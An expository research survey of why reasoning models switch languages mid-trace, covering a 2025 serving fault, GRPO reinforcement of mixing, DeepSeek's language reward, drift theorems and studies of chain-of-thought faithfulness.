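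How long a passage in another language lasts depends mostly on how likely the model is to switch back. Suppose a model writing Chinese has a 0.2% chance of slipping into English at each token. If it has a 50% chance of returning to Chinese at each English token, the English passages average two tokens and make up about 0.4% of the text. If the chance of returning is 1%, they average 100 tokens and make up about 17%. The second text looks much more deliberate, even though the model is equally likely to slip into English at each Chinese token in both cases.

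### Thai and Chinese characters from a server fault

Some language slips start outside the model. In the late summer of 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. On 17 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, that the problem was over and a technical explanation was available. It published the explanation on its engineering site as *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

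One of the three faults began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that ran Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance feature then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared in that context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. According to InfoQ (2025), the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other two faults were a routing error and a compiler bug in the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens. The three overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the causes harder to identify.

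A fault like this can look like a language switch because the vocabulary contains many tokens from other scripts. Of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues classed 18% as Chinese or Japanese and 13% as belonging to other languages outside the Latin script. If an error promoted tokens at random, about three in ten would be in a non-Latin script. Claude's vocabulary may have different proportions, but the same reasoning applies. The Thai characters were not evidence of what Claude was computing, and a correctly configured server would almost never have produced them. Faulty serving is also one of the disputed explanations for DeepSeek-R1's unreadable traces.

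### Recognising a slip

A re-run on software that works correctly can reveal an unlucky random sample or a server fault, because in either case the first foreign token will have a very low probability. A high probability doesn't rule out a mistake, though, because a model can consistently rank a word in the wrong language first, as Qwen3-8B often did.

When the probabilities aren't available, the clearest signs of an error are breaks that no bilingual writer would make, such as Latin letters inside the Chinese name for Everest or a Thai character that means nothing in an English sentence. Syntax errors in code from the same server, or a burst of similar complaints over a few days, would suggest that the software is at fault.

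A foreign word that fits the sentence perfectly can still be a slip. If languages share concepts, a failure in choosing the language will often produce the right meaning in the wrong language, like "called" in Command R's Chinese reply. The length of the foreign passage doesn't show whether the switch was a slip, since one chance token can start a long passage. High uncertainty at the switch doesn't show this either, because flat next-token distributions make slips more likely but also occur where the reasoning could go in several directions.

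In the counting puzzle, the model switches to Chinese at the connective 接下来 ("next"), which makes sense in context and begins several lines of useful Chinese. All of this would be true whether the switch was a slip or helped the model.

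## How training changes the language of reasoning

Training determines how likely a model is to write 接下来 ("next") in the middle of an English trace. A training stage that rewards only right answers can make language mixing more common, even though no stage of ordinary training is designed to teach it.

### Mixing before and after RLVR

Pretraining text contains some language mixing because some people switch languages when they write. Such text is rare, since people switch far more in speech than in writing, but Li and colleagues think models can learn to switch from it. They cite a 2025 study by Zhijun Wang and colleagues on mixed-language text in pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training then suppress switching because they favour monolingual responses.

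To see what each stage does, Li and colleagues gave the MATH500 problems to two families of models.

| Model | Training | Chinese prompts with mixing | Tokens between switches (Chinese prompts) | English prompts with mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 668 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and preference training added | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.0% |
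| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR added | 77.4% | 217 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR added | 29.2% | 586 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 191 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and preference training added | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining, then RLVR only | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and RLVR, with a language reward | 27.1% | 688 | 0.0% |

The Qwen family fits the expected pattern best. Mixing on Chinese prompts fell after fine-tuning and preference training and was much higher in the RLVR models. Longer traces explain part of the rise. Li and colleagues asked the models without RLVR for long reasoning, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still averaged only 672 tokens on Chinese prompts, compared with 1,580 for QwQ-32B-Preview. Measuring the distance between switches accounts for this difference in length, and by that measure QwQ-32B-Preview switched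 about nine times as often as the Instruct model. The later QwQ-32B switched only slightly more often than the base model, so its RLVR may have done little more than reverse the drop caused by fine-tuning and preference training.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from V3-Base using RLVR, with no fine-tuning in between, so comparing the two models should give the best evidence of how RLVR affects language mixing. However, Li and colleagues disregard their V3-Base result because the model often rambled and failed to stop, which leaves no usable baseline. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, named language mixing as one of R1-Zero's main faults, but Li and colleagues found it in fewer of R1-Zero's traces than in those of V3-Base or R1.

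They attribute the lower rate of mixing in R1-Zero than in R1 to their use of greedy decoding, which never picks a foreign word that is only the second most likely. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 in training and 0.6 in tests. They avoided greedy decoding in their tests because it made long traces more repetitive and the results more erratic.

Which model mixed languages more also depends on the measure. Fewer of R1-Zero's traces were mixed, but English made up more of its tokens on Chinese prompts (0.82%, compared with 0.38% for R1). R1-Zero's mixed traces had about two switches each, and R1's had about 16. So R1-Zero seems to have switched into English rarely and stayed for a passage, while R1 switched often but for only a word or two at a time.

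Li and colleagues call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary. Reasoning models usually also go through extra fine-tuning, and the comparison can't separate its effects from those of RLVR.

### How mixing can spread through rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of traces, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each gets a reward r. The advantage of trace i is

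A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

An update makes the tokens in traces with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in traces with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 traces for a Chinese question contain some English, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If 8 traces are right, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so every right trace has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1.

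| Traces | Right | Wrong | Total advantage | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 mixed | 3 | 1 | +2 | +0.50 |
| 12 in Chinese only | 5 | 7 | −2 | −0.17 |

The update therefore favours mixing, although the reward takes no account of language. To estimate how fast mixing spreads, suppose that a single choice at the start of each trace decides whether it will be mixed. Let p be the probability of mixing, a and b the success rates of mixed and unmixed traces, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the step size. On average, an update raises the log-odds of mixing, ln(p / (1 − p)), by

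η · p(1 − p)(a − b) / σ.

With a step size of 1, this is 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.42) / 0.5, or about 0.125, which raises the share of mixed traces from 25% to 27%. If the success rates stay the same, mixed traces become the majority after eight updates. A real run would use a different step size and might take far longer.

The factor p(1 − p) makes growth very slow when mixing is rare. A model that mixes in 0.1% of traces would produce a mixed trace in fewer than 2% of groups of 16, so the reward would rarely have a mixed trace to reinforce. This could help explain why RLVR increased mixing so much on Chinese prompts and hardly at all on English ones, where the Qwen models started with no mixing.

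The update also doesn't depend on why the mixed traces did better. If checking after the words "wait a minute" produces the right answer, the English words get the same advantage as the checking. Luck can also reinforce mixing on a single question. Even if every trace has a 50% chance of being right, at least three of the four mixed traces will be right 31% of the time. DeepSeek's training steps each covered 32 questions, which would cancel out much of this luck. So an increase in mixing during RLVR is evidence that mixed traces earned more reward, but not that mixing caused the higher reward.

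### Checkpoints from one training run

Li and colleagues looked for this process in Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5B model distilled from R1 that other researchers had trained further with GRPO. They tested saved versions from different points in that training on English MATH500 problems.

| Training step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, monolingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
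| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than monolingual ones and became more common overall, much as in the worked example. Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced mixing because mixed responses did better. But the share of mixed responses fell between steps 400 and 600, and it went on to reach 100% even though monolingual responses scored higher at step 1,200.

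The sample was small. All the unrounded percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint, so the monolingual score at step 1,200 probably comes from only nine responses. Oddly, this model mixed languages in a quarter of its responses before the run began, while the two larger R1-distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never did so on English prompts. The table shows that most responses can become mixed during RLVR, but it covers one run of one small model, and mixed responses may have scored higher for reasons other than the mixing.

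### DeepSeek's language consistency reward

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried to remove language mixing from R1's reasoning. They started with thousands of R1-Zero traces that had correct answers, filtered them for mixed languages, and had DeepSeek-V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary. They fine-tuned the model on these examples before reinforcement learning. They also removed mixed-language traces from a later set of about 600,000 reasoning examples.

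During reinforcement learning they added a language consistency reward:

reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace).

DeepSeek added the fraction of a trace's words that are in the target language directly to the reward for the answer. A correct trace with 5% of its words in another language gets 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. A wrong trace entirely in the target language gets 1, as does a correct trace entirely in the wrong language. (A separate reward for correct formatting is the same for all of them.) When some traces are right and others wrong, a few foreign words therefore put a trace at very little disadvantage, while a long foreign passage puts it at a large one. This could be one reason R1's mixed traces contained so many short switches.

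GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If all 16 traces are correct, only the language reward can separate them. Suppose that 15 are fully consistent and one is 98% consistent. That one gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it were entirely in the wrong language. On easy questions, the reward could therefore discourage even single words in another language.

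Guo and colleagues tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. They kept the reward because people find consistent traces easier to read.

Other papers often overstate this result. The test used a 7B distilled model, not DeepSeek-R1, and found only a slight drop, in coding. Yet Li and colleagues write that discouraging mixing in R1 reduced its accuracy, and Wang and colleagues also describe a drop in performance. The coding result might not involve reasoning in two languages, because code is full of English keywords and variable names. If the reward counted these as English words, it would have discouraged the model from drafting code in a Chinese trace.

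R1's scores can't isolate the effect of the language-consistency reward, because DeepSeek changed many things between versions. But they do show that a model can improve a lot while the reward is in use. During R1's first round of reinforcement learning, its score rose from 59.0% to 74.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 57.5% to 63.5% on the LiveCodeBench programming test.

### When accuracy is the only reward

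DeepSeek's questions were all in Chinese or English, the main languages of its base model. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train 1.5B and 7B models, both distilled from R1, on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They tested the trained models on mathematics problems in those languages and five others. They counted a response as consistent only if an automatic detector found the prompt's language, and no other, in both the trace and the answer.

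| Rewards | 1.5B: consistent | 1.5B: correct | 7B: consistent | 7B: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 21.0% | 37.3% | 25.6% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy only | 15.5% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy and a small consistency bonus | 18.6% | 48.0% | 75.1% | 58.6% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 91.8% | 39.9% | 96.9% | 58.9% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 89.5% | 44.6% | 96.9% | 63.7% |

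When accuracy was the only reward, both models became more accurate, and their consistency fell to zero in eight of the ten languages. Zhang and colleagues explain that English responses earned more reward, so the models learned to answer in English. But the 1.5B model still gave consistent responses to 55% of Chinese prompts, and the 7B model to 86%. The researchers' claim that one version trained without a consistency reward responded to every question in English is therefore too strong, at least for the models trained on accuracy alone.

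This is the same process as in the GRPO example, but it leads to traces entirely in English instead of mixed ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Park and colleagues, who found that GRPO can amplify the language imbalances of pretraining within a few hundred updates. RLVR seems to favour whatever language earns the most reward, which can mean more mixing or a complete move to English.

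With the small bonus, a right answer earned 0.9 and consistency earned 0.1. If a model is right with probability e in English and j in Japanese, its expected reward is 0.9e for English and 0.9j + 0.1 for Japanese. English therefore earns more whenever it raises accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. This may be why the bonus failed on the 1.5B model, which was weak in most of the languages. On the 7B model, it worked in French and Portuguese but failed completely in Korean.

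Zhang and colleagues give their model, M-Thinker, a reward of −1 for any response that is inconsistent in language, however good the answer. They also give it extra reward if its reasoning agrees with its own reasoning in English. The penalty made it almost fully consistent in the five training languages. With the penalty but not the extra reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 35.8%, 14 points lower than when it was rewarded only for accuracy. This drop is much larger than the one DeepSeek reported, probably because reasoning in Thai is harder for these models than reasoning in Chinese. The gap was smaller for the 7B M-Thinker after a second round of training. It was within two points of the accuracy-only version, which had only one round.

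### Distilled models mix more

DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from a version of R1. The distilled models didn't go through RLVR themselves. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with their original models on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. Average mixing entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for the 14B Qwen model, from 0.17 to 0.26 for the 32B Qwen model and from 0.07 to 0.23 for the 70B Llama model.

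The models probably didn't copy this mixing from individual examples, because DeepSeek had filtered out mixed traces. But the examples were mostly in Chinese and English. A model trained on long reasoning only in those languages may begin a French puzzle in French and then switch to one of them. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Fine-tuning on consistent text can therefore increase mixing if it covers too few languages. Reasoning models also tend to write longer traces, which may contribute.

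For Chinese prompts, however, the 32B model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The share of English tokens also fell, from 1.42% to 0.24%, although Li and colleagues found that traces with any mixing were more common in the distilled model than in its base (21.2% against 14.8%). The share of English tokens matters more for entropy than the share of traces with any mixing.

### A definition of language drift

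RLVR could also take a trace away from ordinary human language altogether. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to establish when this can happen. For a prompt x, let P be the probability that people would write trace z and answer y, and let π be the probability that the model would. They define the model's language drift as

LD(π) = the average over prompts of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

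where the sum runs over all possible traces and answers. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and it becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that people often write.

Drift in this sense is different from being hard to read. Suppose people begin a certain sentence with "next" half the time and "then" the other half, and almost never with "harbour".

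| Model | "next" | "then" | "harbour" | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes as people do | 50% | 50% | almost 0% | 0 |
| Sometimes writes nonsense | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Nearly always writes "next" | 99% | 1% | almost 0% | 1.61 |

The last model is perfectly readable but has by far the most drift, because it has nearly stopped using a word that people use often.

Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing should count as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages. Under their definition, whether it counts depends on whose writing P describes. The Chinese passage in the counting puzzle would be far less surprising from people who speak Chinese and English than from people who speak only English.

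### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that RLVR allows unlimited drift. They treat an RLVR run as any series of models whose expected reward never falls. They imagine a model that always gives the best answer but first writes the trace that people are least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the original one makes drift grow without limit, while the reward never goes down. The proof shows that RLVR doesn't rule out this drift, but it doesn't show that a real run would produce it.

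According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning can move a model only a limited distance from human language if the model still fits a fixed set of examples at least as well as it did at the start. The limit depends on the examples and the original model, and it could be high.

The third theorem is the most worrying for keeping traces readable. For any cap on drift, there is a higher cap that allows a higher expected reward. To get the maximum reward, a model must always give the answer most likely to be right. People sometimes give other answers, so the model's drift would be infinite. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance, and cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence.

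This doesn't prove that the trace has to change. Suppose people get the counting puzzle right 80% of the time, whatever working they write down. A model writes exactly the same kinds of trace as people do but gives a wrong answer only 1% of the time. Its drift is 0.43. If it cuts its errors to 0.01%, its drift rises to 1.34, and if it cuts them to 0.0001%, to 2.26. Drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, yet every trace is as readable as before. The extra drift may also come with little improvement in accuracy, which rises by less than one percentage point as drift goes from 0.43 to 1.34.

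Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. They say that on a problem people usually get wrong, human-like traces would mostly contain wrong reasoning. If a model wrote such traces and then gave right answers, the traces must have taken on a different meaning.

Sullivan and Koller overlook the possibility that a model writes correct reasoning in plain language. It might write a proof that few people would have thought of but many could follow. The definition would count that proof as drift because people would rarely write it. A right answer after wrong reasoning could also mean that the model didn't rely on the trace. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much accuracy, if any, a developer would lose by keeping traces readable. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how much drift practical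 training requires.

### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift is a side effect of learning to solve new kinds of problem. If a model can already solve a problem, RLVR only has to make its existing reasoning more likely. If it can't, the model has to find new behaviour, and its wording may change too because ordinary language isn't rewarded.

They tested this on three small models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in five runs with RLVR and five separate runs with supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs in all.

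To measure readability, they cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Readability of RLVR traces relative to fine-tuning | How well runs read each other, relative to fine-tuning |
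| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The last two columns add up the differences across the cut-off points, and a negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR made traces harder to follow both for the outside models and for models from other RLVR runs. Sullivan and Koller take the second result as a sign that each run drifted in its own direction. The pattern was similar when they compared versions with about the same accuracy.

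Qwen's RLVR traces were about as readable as its fine-tuned ones. Before training, it often gave the right answer and then kept writing new questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. This fits the idea that drift comes with new behaviour. But Qwen was the only one of the three models with this pattern, and it was also much better at mathematics to begin with.

The test may partly measure familiarity. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, and the outside models may have found that style easier to follow because they had seen similar solutions in training. The RLVR traces that Sullivan and Koller print are repetitive and sometimes confused. In one, "the cost of the dog" means the price of grooming it. But the traces are in understandable English throughout, without switching languages, and are easier to read than the strangest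 traces from large models. Sullivan and Koller also didn't test their third theorem, which would require limiting drift during training and measuring how much accuracy the model lost.

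## How closely the written reasoning follows the hidden computation

RLVR rewards only the answer, so it doesn't guarantee that the trace describes how the model reached that answer. A language switch is evidence about the computation only if the text and the activations are connected. For example, the trace might use the script that the middle layers favour, or the written words might affect the answer rather than accompany a decision the model has already made.

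### Latin script in the layers and in the trace

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They ran the logit lens on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the knights-and-knaves puzzles in Hindi and Arabic. Because many tokens occur in several languages, they recorded only the script of the top-ranked token at each layer, then averaged over the puzzles.

With Hindi puzzles, most layers of R1-Distill-Llama-70B produced Latin-script tokens, and Devanagari appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles grew from two people to eight, both the layers and the traces used more Latin script and less Devanagari. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between script use in the layers and in the traces across difficulty levels.

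| Puzzles | Script | 70B | 32B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.741 | 0.996 | 0.899 |
| Arabic | Latin | 0.717 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.884 |
| Hindi | Latin | 0.888 | 0.917 | 0.897 |

They conclude that language mixing reflects the models' internal processing, and that traces drift into Latin script because the models prefer it internally. That may be true, but several other things could produce correlations this high.

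### Why the correlations are weak evidence

Each correlation is based on at most seven points, one for each difficulty level. If the points were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.95 for the lowest correlation, 0.717, and from about 0.46 to 0.99 for 0.902.

Both series also follow difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. The numbers from 1 to 7, for example, correlate with their squares at 0.98. Trace length tends to grow with difficulty too, so it might correlate with Latin script in the layers about as well as the script of the trace does. Comparing traces of equally difficult puzzles would remove this problem.

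A more serious problem is that the model reads its own trace. Once the trace is in English, the layers will naturally predict more English. Suppose that the layers give a Latin token 95% of the time after English text and 70% of the time after Hindi text, however hard the puzzle is. If a share s of the trace is in English, the Latin share in the layers is

0.95s + 0.70(1 − s) = 0.70 + 0.25s.

If harder puzzles raise s from 20% to 60%, the Latin share in the layers rises from 75% to 85%, and the correlation between the two is exactly 1. But the layers respond to Hindi text as they did before, so they can't be why the model writes more English. Readings from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would not be affected by the model's own text.

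*LinguaMap* (2026) gives some evidence that context has this kind of effect. It applied the logit lens to models answering MMLU questions in five languages, including Hindi and Arabic. With single-language prompts, Qwen's early and middle layers leaned towards English and its final layers shifted towards the language of the prompt. Mixed-language prompts disrupted this shift.

The example also shows that the layers and the trace can be perfectly correlated even when they contain different amounts of each script. At the easiest level, the Latin share was 75% in the layers and 20% in the trace.

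The final layers need separate treatment because their top token is usually the one the model is about to write, so an average that includes them partly compares the output with itself. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) tested Korean versions of Qwen on problem sets labelled Low and Medium, and found a link between layers and output only in the late layers. One version wrote more English on the Medium set than on the Low set, and its late layers gave less probability to Korean tokens. Its middle layers showed no clear difference. The paper says that this result doesn't identify an internal reasoning language.

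Counting only the top token also ignores close runners-up. In the flower example, the middle layer gave "flower" 60% and 花 40%, but this method would record the layer as entirely Latin script. Bayazit and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer in each language. This includes the 40%, and it also counts a word's full probability when it is split between several possible first tokens.

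### The moment before a switch

If the middle layers do favour Latin script, they seem to favour it even while the model is writing Hindi. A preference present at every word could explain why a Hindi trace switches to English rather than Thai, but not, on its own, why it switches at a particular word. Something else has to change, such as how uncertain the model is about the next word or how well the last layers keep to the current language.

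To find out what changes, researchers could compare activations just before a switch with activations at similar places where no switch follows. The places would need to match in difficulty, position in the trace, recent use of each language and type of word. For 接下来 ("next") in the counting puzzle, good matches would be places where the model began a new step and stayed in English.

The activations depend only on the text so far. If a researcher cuts the trace before 接下来 and continues it 16 times, all 16 runs start from identical activations, and only random sampling determines which of them switch to Chinese. An explanation should therefore account for the probability of a Chinese token at each point, not whether one appeared. If the middle layers lean further towards Chinese where that probability is high, this would support the representation reading. If only the last layers differ, a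 failure of language control would be more likely. To test whether the activations cause the switch, the researcher could copy them from a likely switch point into a matched one.

No study from 2026 seems to have made this comparison for language switches in reasoning traces. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) used a similar design for changes of topic. In its task, a model lists items from a category and sometimes jumps from one group of related items to another. Items at a jump had lower next-token probabilities than items within a group, and weaker signals in earlier layers before the model wrote them.

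The closest work on language is Nie and colleagues' comparison of mistaken language switches with correct continuations in Llama 3 8B. The two differed only in the last few layers. If reasoning models behave the same way, a preference for one language in the middle layers would help little in predicting when a switch will happen.

A less demanding approach would be to track changes within a trace. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) divides each trace into five equal phases and compares the internal states with the visible words in each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the internal states and the words changed in more similar ways in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, particularly near the end. Tracking language in the same way would show whether it changes in the layers before or after it changes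 in the text.

### Swapping traces between languages

Testing whether the written words affect the answer is easier, because researchers can change the words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with distilled R1 models and Qwen3 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

They first had to get traces in the languages they wanted. When they asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to think in French, only 5% of the sentences in its traces were French. When they wrote the first sentence of the trace in French and let the model continue, the share rose to 97%. Accuracy on multilingual MMLU was 73% with asking alone and 75% with the French opening sentence. For the 14B model in Bengali, switching from asking to an opening sentence raised the share of Bengali from 2% to 94% but lowered accuracy from 56% to 34%.

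They also checked whether a model answered the same questions correctly in different languages. Of the questions that the 32B model got right in English or German, it got 80% right in both. Zhao and colleagues found more overlap between related languages, but the overlap between English and Chinese was 79%. When they left out Swahili and Yoruba, the average overlap was 0.565 for Indo-European languages and 0.551 for the comparison group. The amount of training data seems to matter more than whether languages are related.

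In one experiment, the 14B model received a school-level problem from MGSM along with its own earlier reasoning trace for the same problem, written in either the same language or a different one. On Telugu questions, accuracy was 38% with Telugu traces and 87% with Chinese ones. On Chinese questions, it was 87% with Chinese traces and 40% with Telugu ones. The language of the trace affected accuracy far more than the language of the question did. However, a complete trace normally states its answer, so the model may often have copied the conclusion without using the steps.

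Finally, Zhao and colleagues translated the traces into English before swapping them, which changes the language but should preserve the reasoning. They say that Swahili and Telugu traces usually worked better in English, but in their results, accuracy rose only from 31% to 32% for Swahili when averaged over all the question languages, and fell from 39% to 35% for Telugu. Translation errors may have hidden some benefit, but the language of a finished trace seems to matter much less than its content.

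If someone translated the Chinese lines in the counting puzzle into English, the answer would probably stay the same. But that wouldn't show that the model itself would have written equally good lines in English.

### Shortened traces and wrong numbers

Zhao and colleagues also damaged the traces. In one test they removed the last third, and in another they changed a number in the final sentence. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MGSM, with each trace in the language of the question:

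| Language | Accuracy lost without the last third | Accuracy lost with a wrong number | Answers that matched the wrong number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26 points | 16 points | 12% |
| German | 30 points | 57 points | 43% |
| Japanese | 30 points | 62 points | 57% |
| Chinese | 14 points | 64 points | 59% |
| Swahili | 20 points | 33 points | 60% |
| Telugu | 22 points gained | 1 point gained | 40% |

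The model could usually solve Chinese problems without the last third of its trace, but when that part contained a wrong number, the model often used it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models may finish the reasoning internally when the text stops early, but copy a plausible conclusion when the text contains one. On Telugu problems, removing the last third more than doubled accuracy.

The paper concludes that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English, but this was true of the 32B model and not of every model. The 7B model copied the wrong number from its trace in 56% of English answers and 46% of French ones. R1-Distill-Llama-70B copied it least often in Chinese (7%, compared with 24% in English). A low figure could also mean that the model read the trace and noticed the mistake.

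Qwen3-32B almost never copied the wrong number in English. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because it had seen the problems in training. But it lost 76 points when they removed the last third of its English traces, and that loss should have been much smaller if it had memorised the answers.

These tests change a large part of a trace or its conclusion, while a language switch may involve a single word in the middle. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that most tests of faithfulness assess whole responses, not individual steps. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several automatic measures, including one that removes one step at a time, with human judgements of 633 traces. None did detectably better than chance on traces with wrong answers. This limitation matters for switches that come when a model is stuck, because Li and colleagues found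 that QwQ-32B-Preview often still failed after such switches.

### Answers that form early

If a model already has the answer before it switches languages, the switch can't help it find that answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers in 11 languages in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They cut off reasoning traces from three distilled R1 models at regular intervals and prompted the models to answer immediately. With no trace, the 32B model got about a fifth of the MGSM problems right in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

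To measure how often the right answer comes before the trace states it, they used

latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr,

where r is the fraction of the trace that the model sees, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correctly answered problems whose answer already appears in the text. For the 32B model, the score on MGSM was 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems from AIME, it was 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili and Telugu.

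The low AIME scores partly reflect low accuracy, because a model that can't solve a problem can't solve it early either. Dividing the score by the corresponding area under the accuracy curve corrects for this. In English, the result is about 71% for MGSM and 33% for AIME, so early answers were less common on hard problems but still occurred. An answer also counts toward the score when the trace has already covered everything except the last addition, so the results with no trace are the clearest evidence of hidden reasoning.

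Some of those early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took the English problems that the 32B model could solve without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. Again without a trace, the model gave the old answer to 32% of the edited problems in at least one of ten attempts. This figure somewhat overstates memorisation, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems across the test. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81%.

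Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers. Its rank changed in a similar way in every language. The answers were numerals, so there were no separate English and Chinese words to track. This avoids a problem with earlier lens studies, but the curves therefore can't show which language, if any, the model was using. The activations for high-resource languages were more similar to those for English, which they take as a sign of an English-centred pathway, but shared concepts with a bias towards English would produce the same similarity.

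By contrast, Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then continued to reflect on it. A language switch after that point can't have helped the model find the answer, though it might help the model check it.

This may even apply to the counting puzzle. The problem is easy, so the model could have had the answer before it wrote the Chinese lines.

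### When the text keeps pace with the model

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early a model's final answer could be predicted from its activations and from its written reasoning. They trained attention probes, small classifiers that combine the activations from all the tokens so far, to predict the answer. Another language model tried to identify the answer from the text of the same partial trace. They call the reasoning performative if the probe can predict the answer long before the other model can.

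DeepSeek-R1's traces for MMLU questions were often performative. In 215 of 522, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the difference was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU. Language switches on hard problems are therefore more likely to be part of the reasoning than switches on questions that mainly test recall.

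Probe results also suggest that models work out some answers as they write. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a probe could read the final answer 18% of the time before the trace began. Within the trace, it could read answers and intermediate results 95% to 100% of the time. But a model can need the trace even when some of its steps are invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers on school-level mathematics often came with invalid traces, especially on harder problems.

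Boppana and colleagues' study of turning points is the closest parallel to a study of language switches. They marked the places where a trace contains backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces had 0.020 of these per step when the probe was confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. Turning points were therefore a sign of uncertainty somewhere in the model's reasoning.

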